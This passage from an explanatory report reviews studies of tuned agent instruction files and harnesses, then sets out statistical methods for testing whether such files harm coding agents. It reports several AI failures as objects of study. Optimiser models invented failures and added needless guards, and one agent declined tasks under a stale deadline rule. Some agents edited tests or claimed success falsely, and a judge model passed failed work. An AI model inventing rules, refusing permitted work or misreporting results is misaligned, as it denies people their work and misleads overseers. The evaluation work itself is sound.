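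ACE adds entries one at a time because models are bad at rewriting a long file. An earlier method had a model rewrite the whole text at every step. In a test of that method, the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent when the text had grown to 18,282 tokens. The next rewrite shrank the text to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent had scored with no added text.

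The main test used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. ACE built its file from training tasks, and the agent then attempted separate test tasks. With the model DeepSeek-V3.1, the average score was 42.4 per cent without a tuned file, 46.4 with GEPA and 59.4 with ACE. ACE still reached 57.2 when the Reflector had no access to the correct answers, because it was still told whether the agent's code ran. These gains are large, but the test tasks presumably involved many of the same apps as the training tasks, so the file could help by recording how each app works.

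Poor feedback can make the file harmful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that misleading signals can pollute it. In one experiment, ACE updated its file while the model labelled terms in financial documents, with no correct answers to check against and no code to run. Accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent. Missing answers don't always lower accuracy, though, as it rose by 11 points on a second financial benchmark under the same conditions.

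### Tuned files on unseen tasks

Results on coding benchmarks are much weaker. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied a tuning loop to the whole harness, including its prompts, tools and memory. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that agents solve through a command line. In one experiment, they tuned and scored the harness on the same tasks. In another, they tuned it on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and scored it on the remaining 34. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt, averaged over two runs.

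| Model | Same tasks, before | Same tasks, after | Unseen tasks, before | Unseen tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.9 | 78.6 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.9 | 57.4 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| Average | 67.6 | 69.7 | 63.2 | 63.2 |

In experiments by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, tuning the harness seems to have barely helped, either on the tasks it was tuned for or on others. The researchers conclude that the loop severely overfits, meaning that it learns shortcuts for its training tasks that don't work elsewhere. But an overfitted harness should do much better on its training tasks, and the average gain there was only 2.1 points. Even that could be chance, because GPT-5.4 mini's score with the original harness differed by 2.5 points between two of the experiments. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures may come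 from the model's own limits, which a better harness can't fix.

Tuning did help on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games with detailed feedback. When Claude Opus 4.8 could revise its harness as it played, its score rose from 43.3 to 77.5. It tuned the harness separately for each game, so this result doesn't show whether the changes would help with other games.

Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026) ran the most relevant experiment for instruction files in *Skill Issue*. They tuned a single text file for each of three Kotlin projects, using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. To create tasks, they undid changes that the project had already accepted and asked the agent to make them again. They compared each run with a run that used an empty file on the same task. The run that passed all the hidden tests won, unless it had edited the tests or falsely claimed success. Smaller differences,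 such as the number of tool calls, broke ties. A score of 0.5 means that the tuned file did no better than an empty one.

Files tuned with GEPA averaged 0.549 on 20 to 26 held-out tasks per project, and files tuned with another optimiser, SkillOpt, averaged 0.501. Neither result differs significantly from 0.5. One SkillOpt file scored 0.437, worse than an empty file, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The six tuning runs cost about $2,000. More tasks would give a clearer answer, but one project, koog, may not have enough, since the researchers got only 119 usable tasks from its 660 accepted changes.

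A maintainer of koog read both of its tuned files and found knowledge that people normally gain only by working on the project, along with general advice that the agent didn't need. On two open issues, the agent took less than half as long with either file as without one. Two issues are too few to establish that the files save time, but the maintainer's assessment suggests that they held some useful information whose effect was lost in the noise of the score.

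Kozyrev and colleagues also describe two failures from their early attempts. At first, each task used the version of the project from the time of the original change, so the optimiser learned from months of old code and wrote claims about folders and functions that no longer existed. The agent followed this advice and failed tasks, which is distortion caused by a file that no person had written. In another attempt, they scored the file by grading its text, and the grade rose without the agent's work improving.

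*Bad Genius* (2026) points out that held-out tasks don't reveal when a tuned harness exploits a feature shared by the entire benchmark. For example, if every bug in a benchmark needs a change to only one file, a tuning loop might learn the rule "never edit more than one file", which would raise the score on held-out tasks but cause trouble in ordinary work. *Bad Genius* proposes changing the benchmark's protocol as well as its tasks, and checking how much of the gain remains. As a similar precaution, *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) also tests its harness on five benchmarks that weren't used in the first stage of tuning.

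### Rules against failures that never happened

An optimiser can also add rules against problems that don't exist. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a simple board game. They showed a language model records of twelve games and asked it to choose from four guards, which are pieces of code that check or alter an agent's moves. One guard blocked a "special-rule violation", which could only be an illegal castling move. That move never occurred unless the researchers inserted it by hand.

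Each move in the records was labelled legal or illegal. The prompt described the records as "failing games" and told the model to remove the failures, but also allowed it to choose no guards. Five models each did 12 runs on each kind of record.

| Games in the record | Runs that added the special-rule guard |
|---|---|
| Some contain an illegal castling move | 60 of 60 |
| All legal, no pattern | 0 of 60 |
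| All legal, some with repeated moves to one square | 15 of 60 |

In the last case, the models reported a failure that hadn't happened. One of them, glm-5.1, wrote that the agent had broken "the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice". The game had no such rule, and every move was labelled legal. The researchers detected these false reports with a simple program that searches the records for illegal castling moves. They had generated the games themselves, so they knew there was nothing to fix and didn't need another language model to judge.

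The overall rate was 25 per cent, but it varied widely between models. Glm-5.1 invented a failure in 11 of its 12 runs, another model did so in three, a third did so in one, and the remaining two never did. Three changes each stopped the inventions. When the researchers replaced the repeated squares with patterns that don't resemble a familiar game rule, no model added the guard in 180 runs. Adding a note that the labels covered every rule of the game reduced the count from 15 of 60 runs to 0. So did a neutral prompt, which described the games as "logged" instead of "failing" and asked for whatever guards they warranted.

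The neutral prompt was not enough when the models worked in a loop. Over four rounds, they could add guards but never remove them, and the loop accepted any addition that didn't lower the score. The score was already perfect, and the models could see this. Even so, the number of runs with the needless guard rose from 1 of 60 after the first round to 11 after the fourth. On average, the guard entered in about 5 per cent of the rounds in which it was still absent. If that chance q stays constant, the probability of having the guard after k rounds is

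1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

which gives about 19 per cent after four rounds and 64 per cent after twenty. The second figure is probably too high, because two models accounted for nearly all the additions and most of them happened in the second round.

Accepting only changes that raise the score helped, but when some games contained real failures, the needless guard was still accepted alongside useful ones in 2 of 60 runs. The most reliable safeguard was to make the model cite a game whose failure the new guard would prevent, and have a program check the citation. With this safeguard, both useful guards were accepted every time, without the needless one.

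The guard did no harm, since it blocked only a move that never occurred, so it was overhead rather than distortion. An invented rule in an instruction file could do more damage, because the agent might act on it in every task, but the experiment doesn't test this. The experiment also used a fixed menu of guards in one artificial game. An optimiser that writes its own rules for a real project might invent more or fewer failures.

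Wang, Chen and colleagues also report that flaws in their earlier security experiment produced a misleading result. Models seemed to add unnecessary defences in 59 of 60 runs, but some of the supposedly harmless text contained real attacks, so the defences were justified. After the researchers fixed this and other flaws, models added defences in 12 of 60 runs with security-related words and in 9 with bland words, which is not a significant difference.

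### One developer's ledger of 118 failures

Rules that respond to real failures can pile up too. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) studied a personal repository of text files and scripts for job applications, language learning and administration. Three agent programs worked on it every day. Whenever an agent made a mistake that might happen again, the policy was to add a written rule or an automatic check, and the developer had to approve each one. The study covers 4 September to 15 October 2026.

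The ledger lists 118 failures. The two largest groups are 48 cases of outdated documentation and 20 in which an agent stated a wrong fact. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi responded to 23 failures with a written rule and to 38 with code, and only corrected the affected text in the other 57. A failure of the same kind happened again in 39 cases. Another 8 went at least a week without a recurrence, and the outcome of the remaining 71 is unknown, mostly because too little time had passed.

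These counts come from one person's repository, which is not an ordinary software project. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi built the system, wrote most of the fixes and resolved disagreements between the two language models that classified the failures. The counts also depend on the effort put into finding and recording failures. Audits on a single day found 35 of the 48 cases of outdated documentation, and the ledger omits mistakes that the developer corrected in conversation.

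AGENTS.md grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then added a check that capped its length. By the end of the study it was down to 1,435 words. But much of the text had moved into other rule files, and the total rose from 4,921 words to 17,366 before a manual clean-up cut it by about a third. It then grew again to 15,122. The length of AGENTS.md was therefore a poor proxy for the total. The cap still had some use, because agents open many of the other files only when a task calls for them.

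Some fixes caused new failures. To stop agents from editing outdated copies of files, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi set up a program that synchronised the repository every few minutes. It ran while agents were working, set their unsaved changes aside 197 times, and sometimes created conflicts in the files they were editing. Another fix blocked dangerous commands, but also a harmless edit that quoted one. Both fixes were code, so they show the side effects of automation more than those of written rules.

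One written rule told agents to stop and ask before doing non-essential technical work when a deadline was near. In a later experiment, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed old tasks, but the agents read the current date from the computer's clock, so old deadlines looked urgent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed the rule and declined 7 of 30 tasks as a result.

The replays tested whether old fixes were still needed. Sonnet 5.5 attempted five tasks that had once gone wrong, three times with the fix and three times without.

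| Past failure | Fix | Failed without fix | Failed with fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated counts in the documentation | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later one had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| A forbidden dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| A command that deletes unsaved work | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Estimating far too long for a quick task | Written rule | Declined | Declined |

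Hassanzadeh Aliabadi concludes that rules can remain after the failures that led to them have stopped. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Only the second row tests whether a written rule is still needed, and it has three runs without the rule. The original failures also involved other models, so an older Sonnet might not have made the mistake either. On the older Sonnet 4.5, 2 of 3 time estimates were far too long both with and without the rule about them.

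The replays do show why a failure's disappearance is poor evidence that a rule worked. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* describes a team that turned comments from human code reviewers into rules. The list grew from 5 to 18, and none of the nine kinds of error the team tracked recurred in 11 recorded sessions. The rules may have prevented these errors, and human reviewers are a better source of rules than an optimiser looking for failures. But nobody ran the agents without the rules, so some of the errors might have stopped anyway.

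## How to test an instruction file for distortion

A test for distortion starts by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the file, and scoring the results with hidden tests. The team in the last example didn't make this comparison. The remaining steps rule out other explanations for a difference in scores and make the experiment large enough to detect one.

### State the objective without using the rule

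The evaluator first writes down what a good result is for each task and chooses hidden tests that measure it. If the score rewards agents for following a rule, it can't show that following the rule did harm.

*Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) describes a tool that tests rules for Claude Code by adding or removing them. In the main experiment, the rules and guides that the tool wrote raised the pass rate by 55.0 percentage points on tasks built around a small project's conventions. One convention was to read the current time only through the project's own clock module. Code that called Python's `date.today()` worked, but it broke the convention and failed the project's automatic checks. The pass rate therefore measured whether code followed the conventions as well as whether it worked. This suits a developer who wants the conventions for their own sake, but the score can't show whether following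 them made the software worse.

Dhuri recorded a digital fingerprint of the hidden tests before any agent ran, so that others could verify that the tests had not changed. Dhuri also searched the transcripts and patches for signs that an agent had read the tests. The search flagged 6 of 807 steps, all of them false alarms. Khatri deleted the later history of each project so that agents could not look up the accepted solution.

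The tests need checking too. Giampieri runs each one on the broken code, where it must fail, and on the repaired code, where it must pass. It must also pass on the repaired code without any tests the original developer added, since an agent has no reason to write those same tests.

Before the experiment, someone should also solve each task while following the rule as strictly as its wording allows. If that solution fails the hidden tests, the evaluator then has to decide, before running the experiment, whether the solution is bad or the tests are too narrow. Dhuri wrote in the registered plan that a solution written within the rules would pass every hidden test, but this was true only on Dhuri's reading of the idempotency rule. A second reader might have noticed the stricter reading in time.

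### Four versions of the file

The agent then attempts every task under at least four conditions: no file, the full file, a neutral file of the same length, and the full file with one rule removed.

| Comparison | What a difference suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Full file and no file | The file changes the results | Whether the rules matter or any text of that length would do the same |
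| Full file and neutral file | The content of the rules matters | Which rule matters, and whether the agent followed it or was only distracted |
| Full file and file minus one rule | That rule matters in the presence of the others | What the rule does alone, or when a similar rule covers for it |

The neutral file, like the one Dhuri used, should resemble the real one in layout but contain nothing an agent could obey or break. Removing a rule also shortens the file, so the evaluator should replace the rule with a neutral sentence of the same length. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives a similar warning about deleting an agent's skill, which also shortens the prompt. The evaluator should also remove rules together if they say nearly the same thing, like the two about small changes in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

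Everything except the instruction file has to stay the same, including the code, tools, time limit, model and harness version. Jarmak rejected one of her designs because one condition altered the repository before the agent saw it, so the two conditions no longer had the same task. A developer's personal instruction file can cause a similar problem if the harness loads it in the "no file" condition. Giampieri alternates between the conditions so that a slow service or a new model version affects both equally.

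The evaluator also needs to confirm that the agent read the text. Giampieri gave the tool 20 useless suggestions and 5 harmful ones, and it kept none of them. But the agent never opened the useless ones or the two harmful ones that came as skills, so the experiment didn't test the effects of their contents. An agent may likewise never open documents that AGENTS.md only points to.

### Tasks that can show harm

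A task that the agent always fails without the file can't reveal harm, because its result can't get worse. The other three harmful suggestions in Giampieri's experiment were rules, which did load. The tool tested them on tasks that the agent mostly failed anyway and returned no verdict, even when one rule made the agent fail a task it had passed without it.

The task set should include both tasks that the agent solves only some of the time and tasks that it normally gets right. A small influence can change the result of a borderline task in either direction, but using these tasks alone would miss harm to work that the agent normally gets right. Codex CLI passed 99.0 per cent of Dhuri's hidden tests without the instruction file, so selecting only borderline tasks would have excluded most of the projects in which the idempotency rule did damage.

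Tasks need separate screening for each agent. Mostly the same tasks were hard for Khatri's two agents, but 6 of the 15 tasks that both attempted were borderline for only one of them. Khatri also tried to identify demanding tasks by counting turns, but Codex records one turn per session however much work it does. This led Khatri to wrongly discard eight demanding tasks, an error that counting tool calls fixed.

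Evaluators shouldn't reuse the screening runs as the results for the "no file" condition. If they select tasks because the agent passed them once, the agent will fail some of them the next time by chance, and the file will look harmful. Fresh runs in every condition avoid this.

Some tasks should separate the rule's wording from its purpose, much as *ImpossibleBench* altered tests to separate passing them from writing correct code. For the idempotency rule, one such task could involve a non-payment request that callers send without a key and might repeat. Each of these tasks should be paired with one in which the wording and purpose agree, such as a payment webhook, so that the experiment can also detect the rule's benefit.

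The evaluator should report results on the conflict tasks separately. If they make up 20 of 200 tasks and the rule makes the agent fail all of them, the average score falls by 10 points, but only because the evaluator chose to include 20. The drop in ordinary work depends on how often such conflicts arise there, which the experiment doesn't measure.

### How many tasks

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if it exists. Khatri estimates from simulations that detecting a 10-point effect with 80 per cent power takes about 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri's own experiment, with 17 tasks and three repeats, had only 57 per cent power to detect even a 30-point effect.

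A standard formula gives a similar answer for one run per task in each condition. Let d be the difference in pass rates and q the share of tasks on which the two conditions give different results. The number of tasks required is approximately

n = (1.96√q + 0.84√(q − d²))² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to a power of 80 per cent. For a 10-point effect, the formula gives 115 tasks if 15 per cent of the results differ and 194 if 25 per cent do. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. If 20 per cent of the results differ, detecting a 10-point effect takes about 154 tasks and detecting a 5-point effect takes about 625.

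Running more tasks usually helps more than repeating the same ones. Suppose the file's true effect varies between tasks with variance v, and the paired difference on a single task varies from run to run with variance w. With n tasks and r repeats of each, the variance of the average difference is

(v + w/r) / n

Adding tasks reduces both terms, while adding repeats reduces only the second. So for the same number of runs, new tasks are at least as informative as repeats about the file's average effect on tasks of that kind.

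The simulation suggests that extra repeats help considerably, although Khatri writes that they barely help. With 17 tasks and a 15-point effect, going from three repeats to ten raised the power from 13 to 58 per cent. That took more than three times as many runs and still left the power below the usual 80 per cent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* used a single task, with 52 runs for each pairing it studied. Such an experiment can measure an effect on that task precisely, but it can't show whether the effect holds on others.

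When only a few tasks are available, repeats are essential because a single run can mislead. In one of Jarmak's evaluations, one configuration led another by 0.054, with an advantage of 0.300 on a single task. After three runs of each configuration, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and the advantage on that task disappeared. Griffiths (2026), in *Measuring AGENTS.md*, ran GitHub Copilot's command-line agent once with a twelve-line file and once without it. On the harder of two tasks, the run with the file was 44 per cent slower. With five runs per condition, the median run with the file was faster on both tasks, by 27 per cent on one and roughly 10 per cent on the other. Five runs on two tasks in one project are still too few to settle whether the file makes the agent faster.

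Running the unchanged file twice gives a direct estimate of the noise. When Giampieri measured one set of rules and skills twice on the same tasks, the pass rates differed by 3.3 points. A similar difference between two files would be weak evidence that one is better than the other.

Jarmak advises choosing, before the experiment starts, the smallest difference that would change the decision. If a team would drop a rule only if it caused a loss of at least five points, it should plan enough runs to detect a five-point loss. If it can't do that many runs, it should accept that the result may be inconclusive.

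### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. An agent attempts 200 tasks, once without the file and once with it.

| | Passes with file | Fails with file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passes without file** | 102 | 18 | 120 |
| **Fails without file** | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| **Total** | 108 | 92 | 200 |

The pass rate falls from 60 to 54 per cent, a loss of (18 − 6)/200, or 6 points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass-or-fail results, uses only the 24 tasks on which the conditions disagree, because the other 176 give no information about which condition is better. If the file had no effect, each of the 24 would be equally likely to favour either condition, like 24 tosses of a fair coin.

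The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6. The number of ways to get six or fewer heads in 24 tosses is

1 + 24 + 276 + 2,024 + 10,626 + 42,504 + 134,596 = 190,051

The probability of six or fewer heads in 24 fair coin tosses is about 0.0113. Doubling this to include 18 or more heads gives p = 0.023. The approximate 95 per cent interval for the loss is 1.3 to 10.7 points.

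Pairing makes a large difference here. An unpaired comparison of the pass rates in the two conditions, 120 of 200 tasks and 108 of 200, would give a p-value of about 0.22. But McNemar's test assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks came from ten projects, the agent might fail several tasks in the same project because of one misunderstanding, and the p-value would be too small. Dhuri allowed for a similar problem by resampling whole projects when calculating the interval for all four agents.

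The estimate of 6 points may also be too high. With 24 disagreements, a split of 17 to 7 gives p = 0.064, so a split must be at least 18 to 6 to be significant at 0.05. If the true loss were 3 points, any significant result with 24 disagreements would overstate it at least twofold. Jarmak warns that small experiments generally have this problem, because only unusually large estimates reach significance.

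### Adding the neutral file and the other rules

So far, the example suggests that the file lowered the pass rate, but not that its rules were the cause. Suppose the agent passes 119 tasks with the neutral file, including 17 that it fails with the real file, and passes 6 others only with the real file. McNemar's test then gives p = 0.035, so the real file's content probably caused the loss.

Now suppose the agent passes only 109 tasks with the neutral file. Twelve of these fail with the real file, and 11 other tasks pass only with the real file. The two files perform almost equally (p = 1.0), and both do worse than no file. The loss would then probably come from the added text rather than the content of the rules, so rewriting the rules would be unlikely to help. A result in between, such as 114, would fit either explanation, and the evaluator would need more tasks to distinguish them.

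The number of tests matters as well. Suppose the split of 18 to 6 came from removing a single rule, and that the evaluator had tested 18 rules this way, as Zhang and colleagues did. Even if none of the rules had any effect, the chance that at least one of 18 independent tests would give a p-value of 0.023 or less is

1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁸ ≈ 0.34

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which raises 0.023 to about 0.41, so the result is no longer evidence against that rule. With 24 disagreements, only a split of at least 20 to 4 would remain significant after the correction. Zhu and colleagues used Holm's method, which is somewhat less strict but treats the smallest p-value the same way.

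No correction is necessary if the evaluator chose one rule before the experiment and tested only that rule. Instead of testing all 18, the evaluator can save runs by first comparing the whole file with no file and with the neutral file, and looking for a harmful rule only if the real file does worse than both. The evaluator can then remove half the rules, see whether the score recovers, and continue with the half that seems to cause the loss. If one rule causes the whole loss, this search takes about five comparisons instead of 18. The evaluator should then test the suspected rule again on new tasks, because random variation in the scores may have led to the wrong rule.

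### Compliance in the runs that got worse

Compliance and outcome need separate scores. *ZORO* (2026) describes a system that makes agents follow rules more reliably, and reports both scores. Compliance with rules about procedure, such as updating a database after changing its design, rose from 35 to 87 per cent, while the completeness of the finished features stayed about the same. Reporting compliance alone would have made the work look much improved.

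A combined score can also hide the difference. Zhu and colleagues counted a trial as successful only if the code worked and followed the requested style. The agent succeeded in 38 of 60 trials when its only guidance was examples in the code. The combined figure doesn't show how many of the other 22 trials produced working code in the wrong style and how many produced broken code in the right style. A test for distortion needs to count the second group.

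The evaluator can then check whether the harm occurred on the tasks the rule applies to, provided those tasks were marked before the experiment. This is safer than comparing compliant runs with the others, which can mislead, as McMillan's data showed, because compliance may depend on the task. Suppose the rule applies to 60 of the 200 tasks in the example, and those 60 include 15 of the 18 losses and 2 of the 6 gains. The other 140 tasks then have 3 losses and 4 gains. The file seems to do damage only where the rule applies, as one would expect if the rule were responsible.

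The traces of the 15 losses should show whether the agent followed the rule and whether doing so caused the failure. The strongest check is to undo the rule's effect in the finished patch and rerun the hidden tests. For example, if the agent wrote its own date parser to avoid adding a library, the evaluator can replace the parser with a library without changing the rest of the patch. If the patch then passes, the agent's parser caused the failure.

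### The agent's final report

The evaluator should also compare each final message with the results of the hidden tests, as Dhuri did to find over-claims. If an agent reports a failure as a success, the developer may not know to fix it before it reaches users.

People need to read at least some of the messages. Dhuri searched them for phrases that claimed success and confirmed the matches by hand. Of the 440 messages in the main experiment in which the agent said the tests passed, 16 turned up only in a second reading of possible matches. Before anyone reads the messages, the evaluator should hide any mention of the rules so that readers don't know which condition each message comes from.

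Evaluators can tell whether an agent misreported what it did or relied on weak tests by keeping separate records of its claims that tests passed and its claims that the task is complete.

### A second agent

An instruction file may harm one agent but not another, so each agent should have its own result. An average over several agents can hide severe harm to one of them or make a problem with one look general. Dhuri found an average loss of 1.3 points when Codex CLI was left out, but between 9.1 and 11.2 points when any one of the other agents was left out instead.

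The second agent also needs enough tasks of its own. Two hundred tasks under four conditions with two agents require 1,600 runs, before any repeats. A smaller experiment on the second agent can reveal a large failure like the one in Codex CLI, but it can't rule out a modest loss.

A new model counts as a new agent, so an earlier result in a rule's favour may not hold for it. One set of rules from Giampieri's tool raised the pass rate by 66.7 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, but by only 5.6 points with Claude Sonnet 5, with an interval that includes zero. Sonnet 5 already followed most of the conventions without the rules. As the benefit of a rule shrinks, even a small harm can outweigh it.

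### When the measure is itself a flawed proxy

Hidden tests are also proxies for good software. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used in several experiments in the earlier sections, found tests that reject correct solutions. A strong agent may repeatedly fail a task with such tests even when its solutions are correct. Selecting tasks that the agent sometimes fails may therefore bring in more tasks with faulty tests.

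A faulty test that rejects correct patches equally often in every condition mainly makes a real effect harder to see. A test that accepts one correct form of the code and rejects another is more dangerous. If a rule leads the agent to write the rejected form, the evaluator will record distortion where there was none. Before anyone blames a rule, a reviewer who doesn't know which condition produced each patch should read the patches that failed only with the instruction file and decide whether they are wrong.

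Some evaluators who have no tests use a language model as a judge, but it can give credit to a failed attempt that reads well. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on simulated customer-service conversations, where a program could check whether the agent had completed the request. A small model judging the records passed 17.3 per cent of the failed attempts when it used ordinary written criteria, and 11.5 per cent when it used criteria tuned on examples whose true outcomes were known.

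Quinn and colleagues describe the improved rate as roughly half the original, but it is about a third lower. The drop comes from three conversations, and the judges' overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The experiment also used a small model and no coding tasks. It therefore gives little guidance on how often a strong judge would pass broken code, but it shows that an evaluator should check a judge against known outcomes.

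Over-crediting can conceal distortion. Let p be the true pass rate, a the share of working patches that the judge passes, and f the share of broken patches that it passes. The pass rate according to the judge is

pa + (1 − p)f

Suppose the true rate is 70 per cent without the file and 64 per cent with it, and the judge passes 95 per cent of working patches in both conditions. The file also asks for a confident summary, which raises the share of broken patches that the judge passes from 17 to 30 per cent. The judge then reports the same pass rate in both conditions:

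- Without the file: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.17 = 0.716
- With the file: 0.64 × 0.95 + 0.36 × 0.30 = 0.716

The six-point loss has disappeared. These figures are invented, but they show why an evaluator should measure the judge's errors separately in each condition. Removing the agent's closing message before judging would help, but comments in the code could still sway the judge.

### Harm that the hidden tests miss

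Even accurate tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to check. A rule might lead an agent to copy code instead of changing a shared function, and the patch could pass every test while making the next change harder. Griffiths attributes the smaller patches in one task to an instruction to limit changes, which stopped the agent from adding unrequested defensive code. Some of that code might have handled bad input that no test included.

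Testers can look for harm to maintainability by giving the finished code from each condition to the same agent, with no instruction file, and asking for a further change. If the agent fails more often or needs many more steps on code written under the rule, the rule probably made the code harder to work with. Dhuri's three-step tasks are close to this test, but the instruction file stayed in place throughout. A single further change can't represent years of maintenance, so experienced developers should also review a sample of patches without knowing which condition produced each one.

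Security needs its own tests, such as attempts to read another user's records or submit malicious input. These tests and automatic scanners can find only the weaknesses they target. A rare but serious vulnerability may have almost no effect on the average pass rate, so the evaluator should list security failures individually. If a rule caused one breach in 200 tasks, McNemar's test would not show a significant difference, but a developer might still have good reason to remove the rule.
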